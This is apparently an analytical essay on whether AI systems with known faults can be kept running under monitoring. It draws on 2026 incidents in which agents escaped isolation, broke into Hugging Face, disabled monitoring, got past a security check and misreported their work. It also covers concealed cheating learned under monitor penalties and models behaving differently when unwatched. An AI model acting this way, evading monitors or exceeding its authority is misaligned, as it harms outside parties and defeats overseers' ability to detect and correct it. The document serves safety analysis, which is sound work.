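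AI models may already be getting harder to monitor. Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models including GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals, but Diario TI gives no measurement of the change. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also said that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives.

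An invented example shows why an operator would want to measure monitorability. Suppose a model's intention is visible in the transcript in 95% of failures. The monitor catches 98% of those and 40% of the rest, for an overall recall of 95%. If the next model's intention is visible in only 70% of failures, the same monitor's recall falls to 81%, and it misses about four times as many. Testing the monitor on old transcripts would not reveal the decline, because they come from the earlier model. An operator therefore has to measure monitorability again for each new model, whether or not it lasts as models improve.

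### Monitors that stop working unnoticed

A monitor can also fail even if the model doesn't change. The monitor usually reads a structured record of what an agent does, and a software update may move the relevant information to a part of the record that it doesn't check. The agent still works, the monitor still runs, and no error appears.

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 cases in which safety evidence failed to reach the decision that depended on it. The cases came from 11 groups of software projects for building AI applications and agents. In one case, a detector in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety rules to AI applications, correctly matched a forbidden pattern. The software still let the output through because nothing connected the match to the decision to block, so better detection would not have helped.

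To confirm each case, Liao ran one version of the software from just before a public repair and one from after it. Liao put a harmless marker, called a canary, in the exact part of the record that the repair concerned, then checked whether the monitor could see it and, where the monitor controlled an action, whether the right action followed. The two checks distinguish a monitor that can't see the marker from one whose warning has no effect. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected an enforcement decision, such as whether to block an output or interrupt a tool.

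Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, so they can't show how common the problem is. They show that a monitor failed before its repair, but not that it had worked earlier and then broke, although in nine cases an existing safety check was supposed to cover the situation. In most of the other nine, the software had gained a new feature, such as image input, that existing safety rules did not yet cover.

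AI agents that write software can also disable monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents disabled part of the company's monitoring during ordinary software work, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

An operator can test for the kind of failure Liao describes by sending a canary through the whole chain after every software change and at regular intervals, and treating a missing alert as a failure of the monitor. Halting an agent when its logs stop arriving would not catch this failure, because the logs still arrive. Control Room's fail-closed design would also miss it, because Control Room would be working normally and would never receive a stop order. A broken monitor could go unnoticed for up to a month with monthly canaries, or a day with daily ones. The operator also has to subtract from $n$ any sessions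 that ran while the monitor was broken. If the monitor was disconnected for two million of the 10 million sessions, the bound on alerts rises from 3 to 3.75 in 10 million, and the operator has no monitoring evidence about those two million.

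## What have companies done when a known fault remained?

A working monitor only produces an alert. People at the company then have to decide whether the system keeps running, under what limits, and what must change before it runs normally again. OpenAI had to make these decisions several times in 2026 because its agents kept exceeding their authority. Its responses ranged from letting a test continue to cancelling a product release.

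### A long-running model, withdrawn and restored

The agent that published its results on a public code site used an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company allowed only limited internal use, and by monitoring that use, it found failures that its earlier tests had missed.

The model took about an hour to find a way out of its restricted environment before it published the results. That is enough time for a monitor that checks every 30 minutes and a reviewer who needs another 30, provided the monitor detects the first attempts. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already read it. Six later record entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted during another company's test. The damage was trivial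 because the post described a better way to train a small language model. If it had contained customers' records, other participants would also have read those before OpenAI withdrew it.

In another instance, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on, and got past a security check that had blocked its first attempt. It described its intentions in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A reviewer who read the whole session could have seen what it was doing, but many of the controls examined one action at a time.

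OpenAI paused access to the model. It then turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model further, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. Alerting the user avoids a queue for central review, and the user knows best what the task was. But the user also wants the task finished, and users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its requests. If users dismissed the monitor's pauses as readily, the pauses would prevent little harm.

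To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. It did not report how many situations it replayed or what share of the actions the safeguards caught. The replays were imperfect copies, so the model did not always attempt the same thing again. Even if the safeguards missed no serious failures in a hypothetical set of 20 independent ones, the true share of serious misses could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

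The low-severity grade is debatable too. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines that belonged to its user and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, for no good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. Neither event did much damage, though in the second case this was luck. Operators will record such an event as minor if they grade severity by what happened rather than treating it as a near miss because of what could have happened.

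OpenAI restored limited internal access after this test. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had also been adjusting them to interrupt users less often, since the first version was deliberately cautious. How much the lack of observed failures shows depends on the monitor's recall, the share of actual circumventions it detects, which OpenAI did not publish. The case is therefore better evidence for monitoring as a way to learn about a hazard than as a substitute for fixing it.

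### The alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face incident happened during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden the models' full ability. Isolation from the internet was therefore the main protection. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it did not run them on this evaluation.

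Staff still received several warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and the company's shorter account give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
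| 4–5 July | Agents' activity disabled a shared software service, and responders found that it had been under unauthorised control | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | None, because OpenAI did not yet know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
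| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected its agents to the break-in |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but nobody gave the order to stop. Detection therefore worked at least once, but $p$, the probability of a response in time, was zero. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That warning would have prevented nothing if the person on call had made the same judgement as the responders in June.

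One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so signs of an attack did not look out of place. Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in late May, and the June responders had identified it too, but OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or understand the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI writes in its shorter account that some early signals *should* have triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it writes only that they *could* have.

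OpenAI's July response fixed particular weaknesses but did not change the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day by another route. The known fault remained, and OpenAI had not applied its reasoning monitors to the evaluation or reduced the agents' motive to misbehave.

A partial fix already existed. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the standard instructions and surrounding software from its products, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. This roughly matches the 99% fix in the worked example, although the figure comes from OpenAI's own test of a failure it had just studied. OpenAI had left these protections out to measure what the models could do without them. Including them would have interfered with that measurement, but the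 company could have limited the tests until it had strengthened their isolation.

OpenAI could also have restricted the evaluation itself. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Removing the unsolved tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might have prevented much of the misbehaviour. The association doesn't prove this, since the agents with the hardest tasks also tended to work longest.

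Stopping the model everywhere took longer than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, and ended training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. Staff then found another copy from the same family in light use and shut it down on 29 July. An operator that measures its response time only up to the first shutdown will miss this delay, and a forgotten copy is also a gap in monitoring coverage.

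### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while other work had to wait for further changes.

A second concern soon followed. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a term from its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement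 learning on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

According to Fortune (2026), the pause was OpenAI's first of its kind, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. The framework worked partly as a stop rule. OpenAI had committed to this rule before it built Astra, whereas at Whakaari nobody had decided what the tour companies would do when the alert level rose. The rule also applied when the company could not rule out a danger, even without proof of one. This makes sense when $\lambda$ and $H$ are unknown, because the operator must justify continuing instead of others having to justify a stop.

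But the rule concerned what a model could do, so it didn't address the fault behind the Hugging Face incident, which was how models tended to behave. A very capable model that stays within its authority is less dangerous than a slightly weaker one that doesn't. OpenAI acknowledged the gap by promising to broaden the framework and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

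The pause was also partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. Some of this is unavoidable, because a developer can't test a safeguard without running the model. But it means staff must rely on monitoring while they find out whether the faulty system is safe to run. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the stronger environments first, which at least gave priority to the research most likely to produce a fix.

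Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also considered it a legitimate effort, and argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it. If he is right, the company had a commercial reason to pause as well as a safety reason, and there may be no commercial reason to do so in future cases.

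### A training run that reached the internet

On 20 September, a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. This was the run that monitors flagged within 15 minutes and staff took about two and a half hours to stop by hand. The 20 September date comes from OpenAI's report, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, probably in error.

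The model was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it looked for other ways to find the answer. Once it had a working connection to the chatbot, it sent 18 more questions, including four that asked for better ways to reach the web. The direct harm was negligible compared with the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI nevertheless responded much more forcefully than it had in June, when it let the evaluation continue. It stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The company said its safety case had depended on two assumptions, that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Monitoring had detected the access this time, but OpenAI did not continue with monitoring as its only safeguard after the first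 assumption failed. The failed automatic stop gave OpenAI another reason to pause, since an alert offers little protection without a reliable way to stop the run.

OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, even though its training rewards had already penalised the behaviour correctly and needed no obvious correction. The behaviour had occurred despite the penalty. Penalising a fault during training may make it rarer, but not rare enough to do without other protection.

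OpenAI would lift the pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. It added network blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the connection. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted eleven days at most. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

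OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. Models can instead practise browsing on a stored copy of the web, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This restriction makes training less useful, because a stored copy can't reproduce everything on live websites, but it also removes many ways for a failure to affect outsiders. OpenAI presented it as the responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, which in effect meant that the company no longer trusted its monitors to make live access safe enough.

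After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some network connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found a way to pass information between environments that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI says it has dealt with these weaknesses, but a more capable model could find others. The new restriction on internet access therefore still leaves some risk, and monitoring is needed as a backup.

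OpenAI did not make outside approval a condition for restarting training. METR and Redwood Research published their findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. They had visited in the summer, so their findings don't show that the October controls were inadequate. But when OpenAI resumed training, the public had only the company's own assessment of its safeguards.

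### A product that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding agent. It cancelled the release in late September after finding in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed its authority without checking with the user.

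GPT-6.1 Astra had much the same fault as the long-running model, and the fault again seemed connected with persistence. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks, but it sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within permitted limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and continue refining the underlying model.

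OpenAI could have released the model behind a stronger monitor. It already had GPT-6 Astra, which helps explain why it didn't, since a release would have gained only the difference in value between the two models. In the worked example, full operation is worth \$4.3 million a month when each harmful failure costs \$100,000. Suppose a new model raised the monthly benefit by \$0.3 million but doubled the number of failures. Running it would still be worth \$4.1 million a month, but the company would be better off keeping the old model.

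False reports also weaken the monitoring itself. The long-running model openly described getting past a security check, but if a model gives a misleading account of its work, a user who receives an alert has less reliable information for judging that alert. The fault may therefore lower both $d$ and $p$, which makes monitoring alone a particularly poor plan for a fault in honesty.

### Browser agents that stayed in service

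OpenAI kept its browser agent in service and Anthropic continued to develop its own, without waiting for a complete fix for prompt injection.

But the companies did not rely on monitoring alone. OpenAI retrained its agent against the attacks it had found, and the results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how much combined safeguards can help. If one in 10,000 of ten million monthly sessions were attacked, there would be 1,000 attacks a month. At the reported success rates of 31.5% without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, the safeguards would cut successful attacks from 315 a month to five. That 98% reduction is close to the 99% fix in the worked example. The calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the tested ones. Companies also can't control how often attackers try. If they tried a hundred times as often, 500 attacks a month would succeed even with the safeguards.

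Keeping a product with a known fault in service is easier to defend when each failure affects one person's accounts and the developer can remove dangerous permissions. It is harder to defend when the user doesn't understand the risk. The developer has a reason to keep the product in service because suspending it would lose revenue, while the user bears the harm if a bank account is emptied.

### What separated continuing from stopping

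| Decision | What the developer knew | What it changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | It had evaded restrictions in limited use | Tests, training, monitoring and user control | Pause, then limited use |
| ExploitGym, 27 June | Agents were misusing a shared service | Nothing that stopped the run | Continued operation |
| ExploitGym, 7 July | Agents had taken control of that service | Repairs to known weaknesses | Resumption, then the break-in |
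| Frontier training, August | Models had escaped isolation, and Astra might be critically capable | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Partial pause, then gradual resumption |
| Frontier training, September | A model had reached the internet | Network blocks, red-teaming and no live internet | Pause, then restricted training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its authority and misreported its work | Further research | No release |
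| Browser agents | Hidden instructions could hijack them | Retraining and other safeguards | Continued operation |

The decision of 27 June came closest to a monitoring-only plan, though none of these decisions was deliberately one. Responders knew that agents were already using the shared service to get around their isolation, and the run continued while OpenAI relied on its security tools to report anything worse. Within about a week the agents had disabled the service. This is one case with weak monitoring and no stop rule, so it can't show that every monitoring-only plan would fail. But it does show that staff can end up with such a plan without choosing it, when they see a fault and let the system keep running.

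The June alert revealed a more serious compromise but stopped nothing, while in September a few questions to a chatbot led to a pause across OpenAI's most capable models. The amount of harm already done therefore does not explain the decisions. They differed partly because OpenAI knew more by September. It had seen where a similar escape could lead, and it had written down the assumptions on which its safety depended. When one proved false, staff could decide that the argument for continuing had failed without first estimating the harm from that run.

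These decisions came within a few months of each other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the safety case and how much from the embarrassment of July. Public pressure had also grown. Condon reports that the September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. A company may be more cautious while lawmakers and journalists are watching than it is a year later.

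The consequences of stopping also mattered. Pausing internal research delays future products, and OpenAI described the expense and delay as considerable, but customers could keep using the products they already had. Withdrawing a browser agent would take away a product they were using. This may explain why the developers accepted a known fault in products while OpenAI paused research that had caused little or no outside harm. It is not obvious that companies should be more cautious with research than with products, since customers outnumber researchers and are less able to supervise an agent.

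When OpenAI resumed work, it usually combined monitoring with a restriction or a change to the model. The exception was on 7 July, when it repaired the weaknesses it had found, and agents escaped again within a day. The later restrictions lasted longer. However, they have had less time to fail than the slope monitoring at Åknes or the blood tests for clozapine, and OpenAI keeps replacing the models they apply to.

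### What the public record cannot show

OpenAI made most of these decisions and wrote most of the evidence about them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta separately reported similar escapes from isolated test environments, so the fault is not unique to OpenAI. But OpenAI's choices can't show how other developers decide, and a company can look worse than others because it publishes more about its failures.

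OpenAI has also been slow to disclose relevant incidents. Its agents wrote to a dormant German wiki about software development, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and used the edit history to reconstruct deleted pages. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI then promised to publish rules for reporting misaligned behaviour.

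Outsiders can sometimes detect a failure this way because it leaves traces on systems the developer doesn't control, but they can't see one that stays inside the company's network. They may also be unable to confirm who was responsible. Condon reports that the AI evaluator Transluce attributed an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education website to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, but OpenAI had not confirmed it.

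By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Singh. The number of organisations is not a failure rate, since one run can affect many organisations and several runs can affect the same one. To estimate $\lambda$, outsiders would need to know how many runs OpenAI reviewed, how it chose them and how many contained a failure. To judge the pauses, they would also need to know what alternatives staff considered and how much harm staff expected from each.

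Decisions to continue are especially hard to study because an on-call engineer who lets a run continue may leave only an internal note. A pause can delay a product and is often announced. The public learned about the decision of 27 June because a break-in followed and OpenAI investigated its causes. Studying similar decisions that ended without visible harm could show whether the engineers usually judged well or had been lucky, but outsiders don't know how many there were.

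## Does the case hold for more capable systems and irreversible harm?

An engineer who wrongly lets a run continue can often stop it the next day and repair the damage. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes *low-stakes* settings, where people can notice and correct errors before they add up, from *high-stakes* settings, where nobody can undo even one failure. Keeping a faulty system running because it is monitored is much easier to defend in low-stakes settings.

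### What the stakes do to the decision

In a low-stakes setting, a warning can be useful even if it comes after the harm. Suppose a new version of a coding agent deletes 20 users' files a day, and each deletion costs \$2,000 to fix. If the company takes five days to notice the problem through monitoring and restore the old version, it loses \$200,000 but prevents all later deletions. The operator mainly needs to know how fast harm accumulates and how long a correction takes.

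In a high-stakes setting, correcting the fault afterwards is too late, so the whole chain from precursor to stop has to work every time. Suppose a system starts a potentially irreversible failure once a century on average. The chain in the worked example stops about half of all failures, which would leave a 14% risk of irreversible harm over thirty years. A chain that stops 99% would reduce it to 0.3%.

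The decision rule for recoverable harm needs a price for each failure. For permanent harm, the operator can instead compare running the system for another year with waiting a year. Let $b$ be the benefit of a year's operation, $W$ the value of everything that a failure would destroy for good, and $x$ the probability of such a failure during the year, with all safeguards in place. If waiting costs only the year's benefit, running the system is worthwhile only when

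$$x < \frac{b}{W}.$$

If the potential loss equals a thousand years of benefit, $x$ must be below one in a thousand. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 3,000 years without a failure to show this from the record alone. The operator also cannot rely on learning from early failures, because even one would be unacceptable.

The stakes depend on the setting as well as the model. Deleting a database is irreversible only if there is no backup, so an operator can sometimes use containment to turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one. Irreversible harm can also be small. OpenAI couldn't make other contestants forget the results its agent had published, but publishing them did little harm.

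*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters, however severe, from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Loss of influence could begin without an acute disaster, if people gradually handed over so many decisions that they had no realistic way to take them back. A monitor that grades one session at a time could rate every step of that handover as harmless. A setting is therefore low-stakes only if somebody also tracks how errors add up across sessions.

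### How AI faults differ from passive hazards

Rock slopes and metal cracks can cause irreversible harm too, but an AI system's failure rate can change with each new model.

In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby explain how aircraft engineers gain confidence in very low failure rates without testing for 115,000 years. If a system runs for $n$ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is only about 50%. A simple model that gives this result treats all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand. After $n$ hours without a failure, a rate $\lambda$ has a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda n}$. Averaging the chance of surviving $m$ more hours, $e^{-\lambda m}$, over those weights gives

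$$P(\text{no failure in } m \text{ more hours}) = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing, the chance of 100,000 hours without a failure would be only about 1%, because a short test provides little evidence about rare failures.

Knowing how the system works improves these odds. If engineers have good reason to think that a design contains no critical faults, Bloomfield and Rushby's method lets them use $n$ hours without failure to forecast about $10n$ more. Ten thousand hours of testing can then justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and a good first year can justify a larger fleet in the second. This gradual approach, called bootstrapping, resembles a monitored release of an AI model. But it requires an understanding of the system that nobody has for AI models, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the tenfold forecast may not be justified for systems containing AI. It also requires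 the system in the second year to be much the same as in the first. Each new model reduces that similarity, and how far its predecessor's record applies to it is a matter of judgement.

New abilities can also appear abruptly. OpenAI gave its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year before an upgraded model began to answer long-standing questions one after another, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says it was not obvious in advance when such abilities would emerge. A safety plan based on the earlier model's limits would have been out of date within weeks of the upgrade.

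An AI system may also behave differently when it knows it is being monitored. If failures occur at random, a monitor with 94% coverage, the upper estimate for OpenAI's internal system in July 2026, misses only 6% of them for lack of coverage. If a system misbehaved only where it correctly judged that it was unmonitored, the same monitor could miss nearly all of its failures. Coverage that would be reassuring for a dam may therefore provide little assurance for a system that can tell what is monitored.

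A model that expects constant monitoring might also behave well all the time. But its good behaviour would then depend on the monitor, and an outage could remove both the deterrent and the means of detecting failures. The expectation of being watched would also make tests less informative. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating or training them, and staged failures are the main way to measure a monitor's recall. The present evidence is mixed, since OpenAI found that some models heeded warnings more in real use than in similar tests.

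Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. A model that can avoid monitoring won't necessarily do so, and an operator can reasonably rely on its usual behavior when errors are correctable. If a single failure would be permanent, the operator has to plan for what the model can do.

### What training against a monitor does

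OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide signs of misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave. Suppose a model can attempt a hard task honestly, cheat openly or cheat covertly. If training subtracts one point whenever the monitor catches it cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by hiding its cheating from the monitor.

| Behaviour | Average reward before penalties | Share caught | Average reward after penalties |
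|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |
| Open cheating | 1.00 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 1.00 | 10% | 0.90 |

The penalty makes honesty earn more reward than open cheating, but concealed cheating still earns the most. If the model moves from open to concealed cheating, alerts fall by 89% while the amount of cheating stays the same. An operator who sees only the alerts would think the training had worked.

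For honesty to earn the most reward, the monitor would have to catch more than 40% of the concealed cheating, or the penalty would have to exceed four points. But a larger penalty punishes honest work more harshly after a false alarm, and it increases the reward for finding an even better way to conceal the cheating. Penalties are therefore most useful for misbehaviour that the model can't easily hide from the monitor.

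OpenAI's policy of leaving rewards unchanged when a misalignment monitor raises an alert removes the direct pressure on a model to hide misbehaviour, but weaker pressure can remain. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts, it may select the best-behaved version or the one whose misbehaviour is hardest to detect. Retraining a model on failures that a monitor found could have a similar effect. Aircraft inspection differs in this respect, because repairing visible cracks doesn't make other cracks harder to see.

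Outside researchers have begun to examine whether this has happened at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements the company signed with four assessors on 16 November 2026. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. They will also look for attempts at subversion during red-teaming and internal use. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, finding no attempts will be only weak evidence that there were none.

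Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Safe use through system design

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) would avoid depending on the model's honesty at all. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they argue that "aligning" opaque models is intractable, and that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely instead of trying to build safe AI. They start from the application. If a system has a specific purpose, such as planning deliveries, engineers can list the harms it could cause, estimate their size and work out how reliable each safeguard needs to be. They can then divide the system into separate parts, check the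 AI's output at runtime and design the whole to fail safely.

A simple external limit avoids many of the problems with monitoring. If ordinary software stops an agent from spending more than \$1,000 a month, the limit applies whether the agent is confused, hijacked or deceptive. It still applies if the agent knows about it or the developer installs a new model. The engineer only has to show that the limit works, which is far easier than showing what the model will do.

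The approach becomes harder to apply as the AI takes over more of the system. For agents that do whatever a person can do at a computer, Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correct behavior is difficult to specify or check. The checks will then probably need AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby want such checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and "demonstrably more reliable". A checker for the most capable model in existence can't be more capable than that model, so its greater reliability would have to come from having an easier task or from using information that the model can't alter.

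The Hugging Face incident is a hard test for this position. OpenAI relied on isolation, an external safeguard, but its agents got out. Red-teaming agents later found weaknesses in almost every remaining network connection. Bloomfield and Rushby could fairly reply that the failure of a poorly built barrier doesn't discredit well-built ones. But engineers usually design barriers to withstand wear, accidents and known attacks, while a barrier around a capable agent must also withstand something that keeps searching for flaws. Relying on external safeguards is sound in principle, but the incident shows that this standard is hard to meet.

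In October 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that threats to humanity's existence are remote because current technology is far from general intelligence, and that attention to these threats distracts from the harm that fairly capable systems can already do. Less than a year later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might eventually see GPT-6 Astra as the start of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. Brockman is not a neutral source and the term has no agreed definition, but it has become harder to base a safety plan on the assumption that such systems are far away.

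They argue that if there is a real existential threat, even an unlikely one, it would demand "massive assurance", which tests and protections built into a model cannot provide.

### More layers and better monitors

One principle in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is defence in depth, which means stacking safeguards so that others remain if one fails. The document also commits the company to seeking safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

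There are good reasons to expect this to work. As with the three aircraft inspections, three independent layers that each stop 90% of failures let only one in a thousand through. A more capable model can also make a better monitor, and OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught more cases than those based on its two smaller models. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a reviewer can recognise that an agent has used someone else's password without being able to do the agent's research. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can also learn from small failures before they face large ones.

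The one-in-a-thousand figure assumes that failures happen at random. If an agent makes a thousand independent attempts to get past the layers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and it is higher if the agent learns from each attempt. Every failed attempt also gives a monitor another chance to raise an alert, so persistence can work against the agent, but only if somebody acts on the early alerts. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders saw an early alert and let the evaluation continue.

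Monitors also have to improve fast enough. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap",

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t),$$

where $C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do at time $t$ and $C_{\text{control}}$ for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has an agreed scale for either quantity, so the equation can't produce a safety score. A widening gap may still leave enough control, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

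The equation does help separate the claim that AI monitors are improving along with the models from the claim that operators are losing ground. Both would be true if, over three generations, recall on a fixed set of old failures rose with each new monitor, from 80% to 95%, while recall on the newest model's failures fell from 90% to 70%.

OpenAI's leaders are not confident that monitoring will keep up with more capable systems. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models advance. He thinks AI will help with monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up if training accelerates, which he says could begin as soon as 2027. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman as writing that monitorability and alignment would be the immediate limits on progress. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*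 describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because the complexity that comes with new levels of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

Mowshowitz further objects in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI development has already had several sudden changes, and that many current trends in behaviour could reverse in sufficiently capable systems. If so, a long record of small, correctable failures could give developers false confidence about the next model.

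### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that there is no second try with a system able to defeat its overseers. This is the hardest objection to monitoring because it applies even to a monitor that catches everything. In the chain from precursor to stop, such a system would reduce $e$, the probability that a timely response prevents the harm. If the system can defeat every response, $e$ is zero and monitoring prevents no harm, however good the detection.

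The position also casts doubt on evidence from earlier systems, because every successful shutdown so far involved a system that could not prevent it. The first system that could would differ from all of them in the respect that matters most, and if it did prevent its shutdown, nobody could use the lesson to improve the next attempt. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, but this method requires investigators who survive and remain in control.

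Sienicki and Sienicki explain that more resources or continued operation could be useful for many different objectives, so a system might resist interference simply to finish a task, without any hostility. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that capable AI need not seek power.

The claim is close to true by definition once a system is able and inclined to defeat all its overseers. The dispute is about whether developers will build such a system before they can verify its intentions, and whether they would recognise it in time. Developers do get a second try after a partial failure. For example, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, the company still shut down every copy it found. Defenders of gradual development can cite this as a warning that came early enough to act on. But one could infer from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that the company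 recovered because the agents were not yet capable enough to prevent it.

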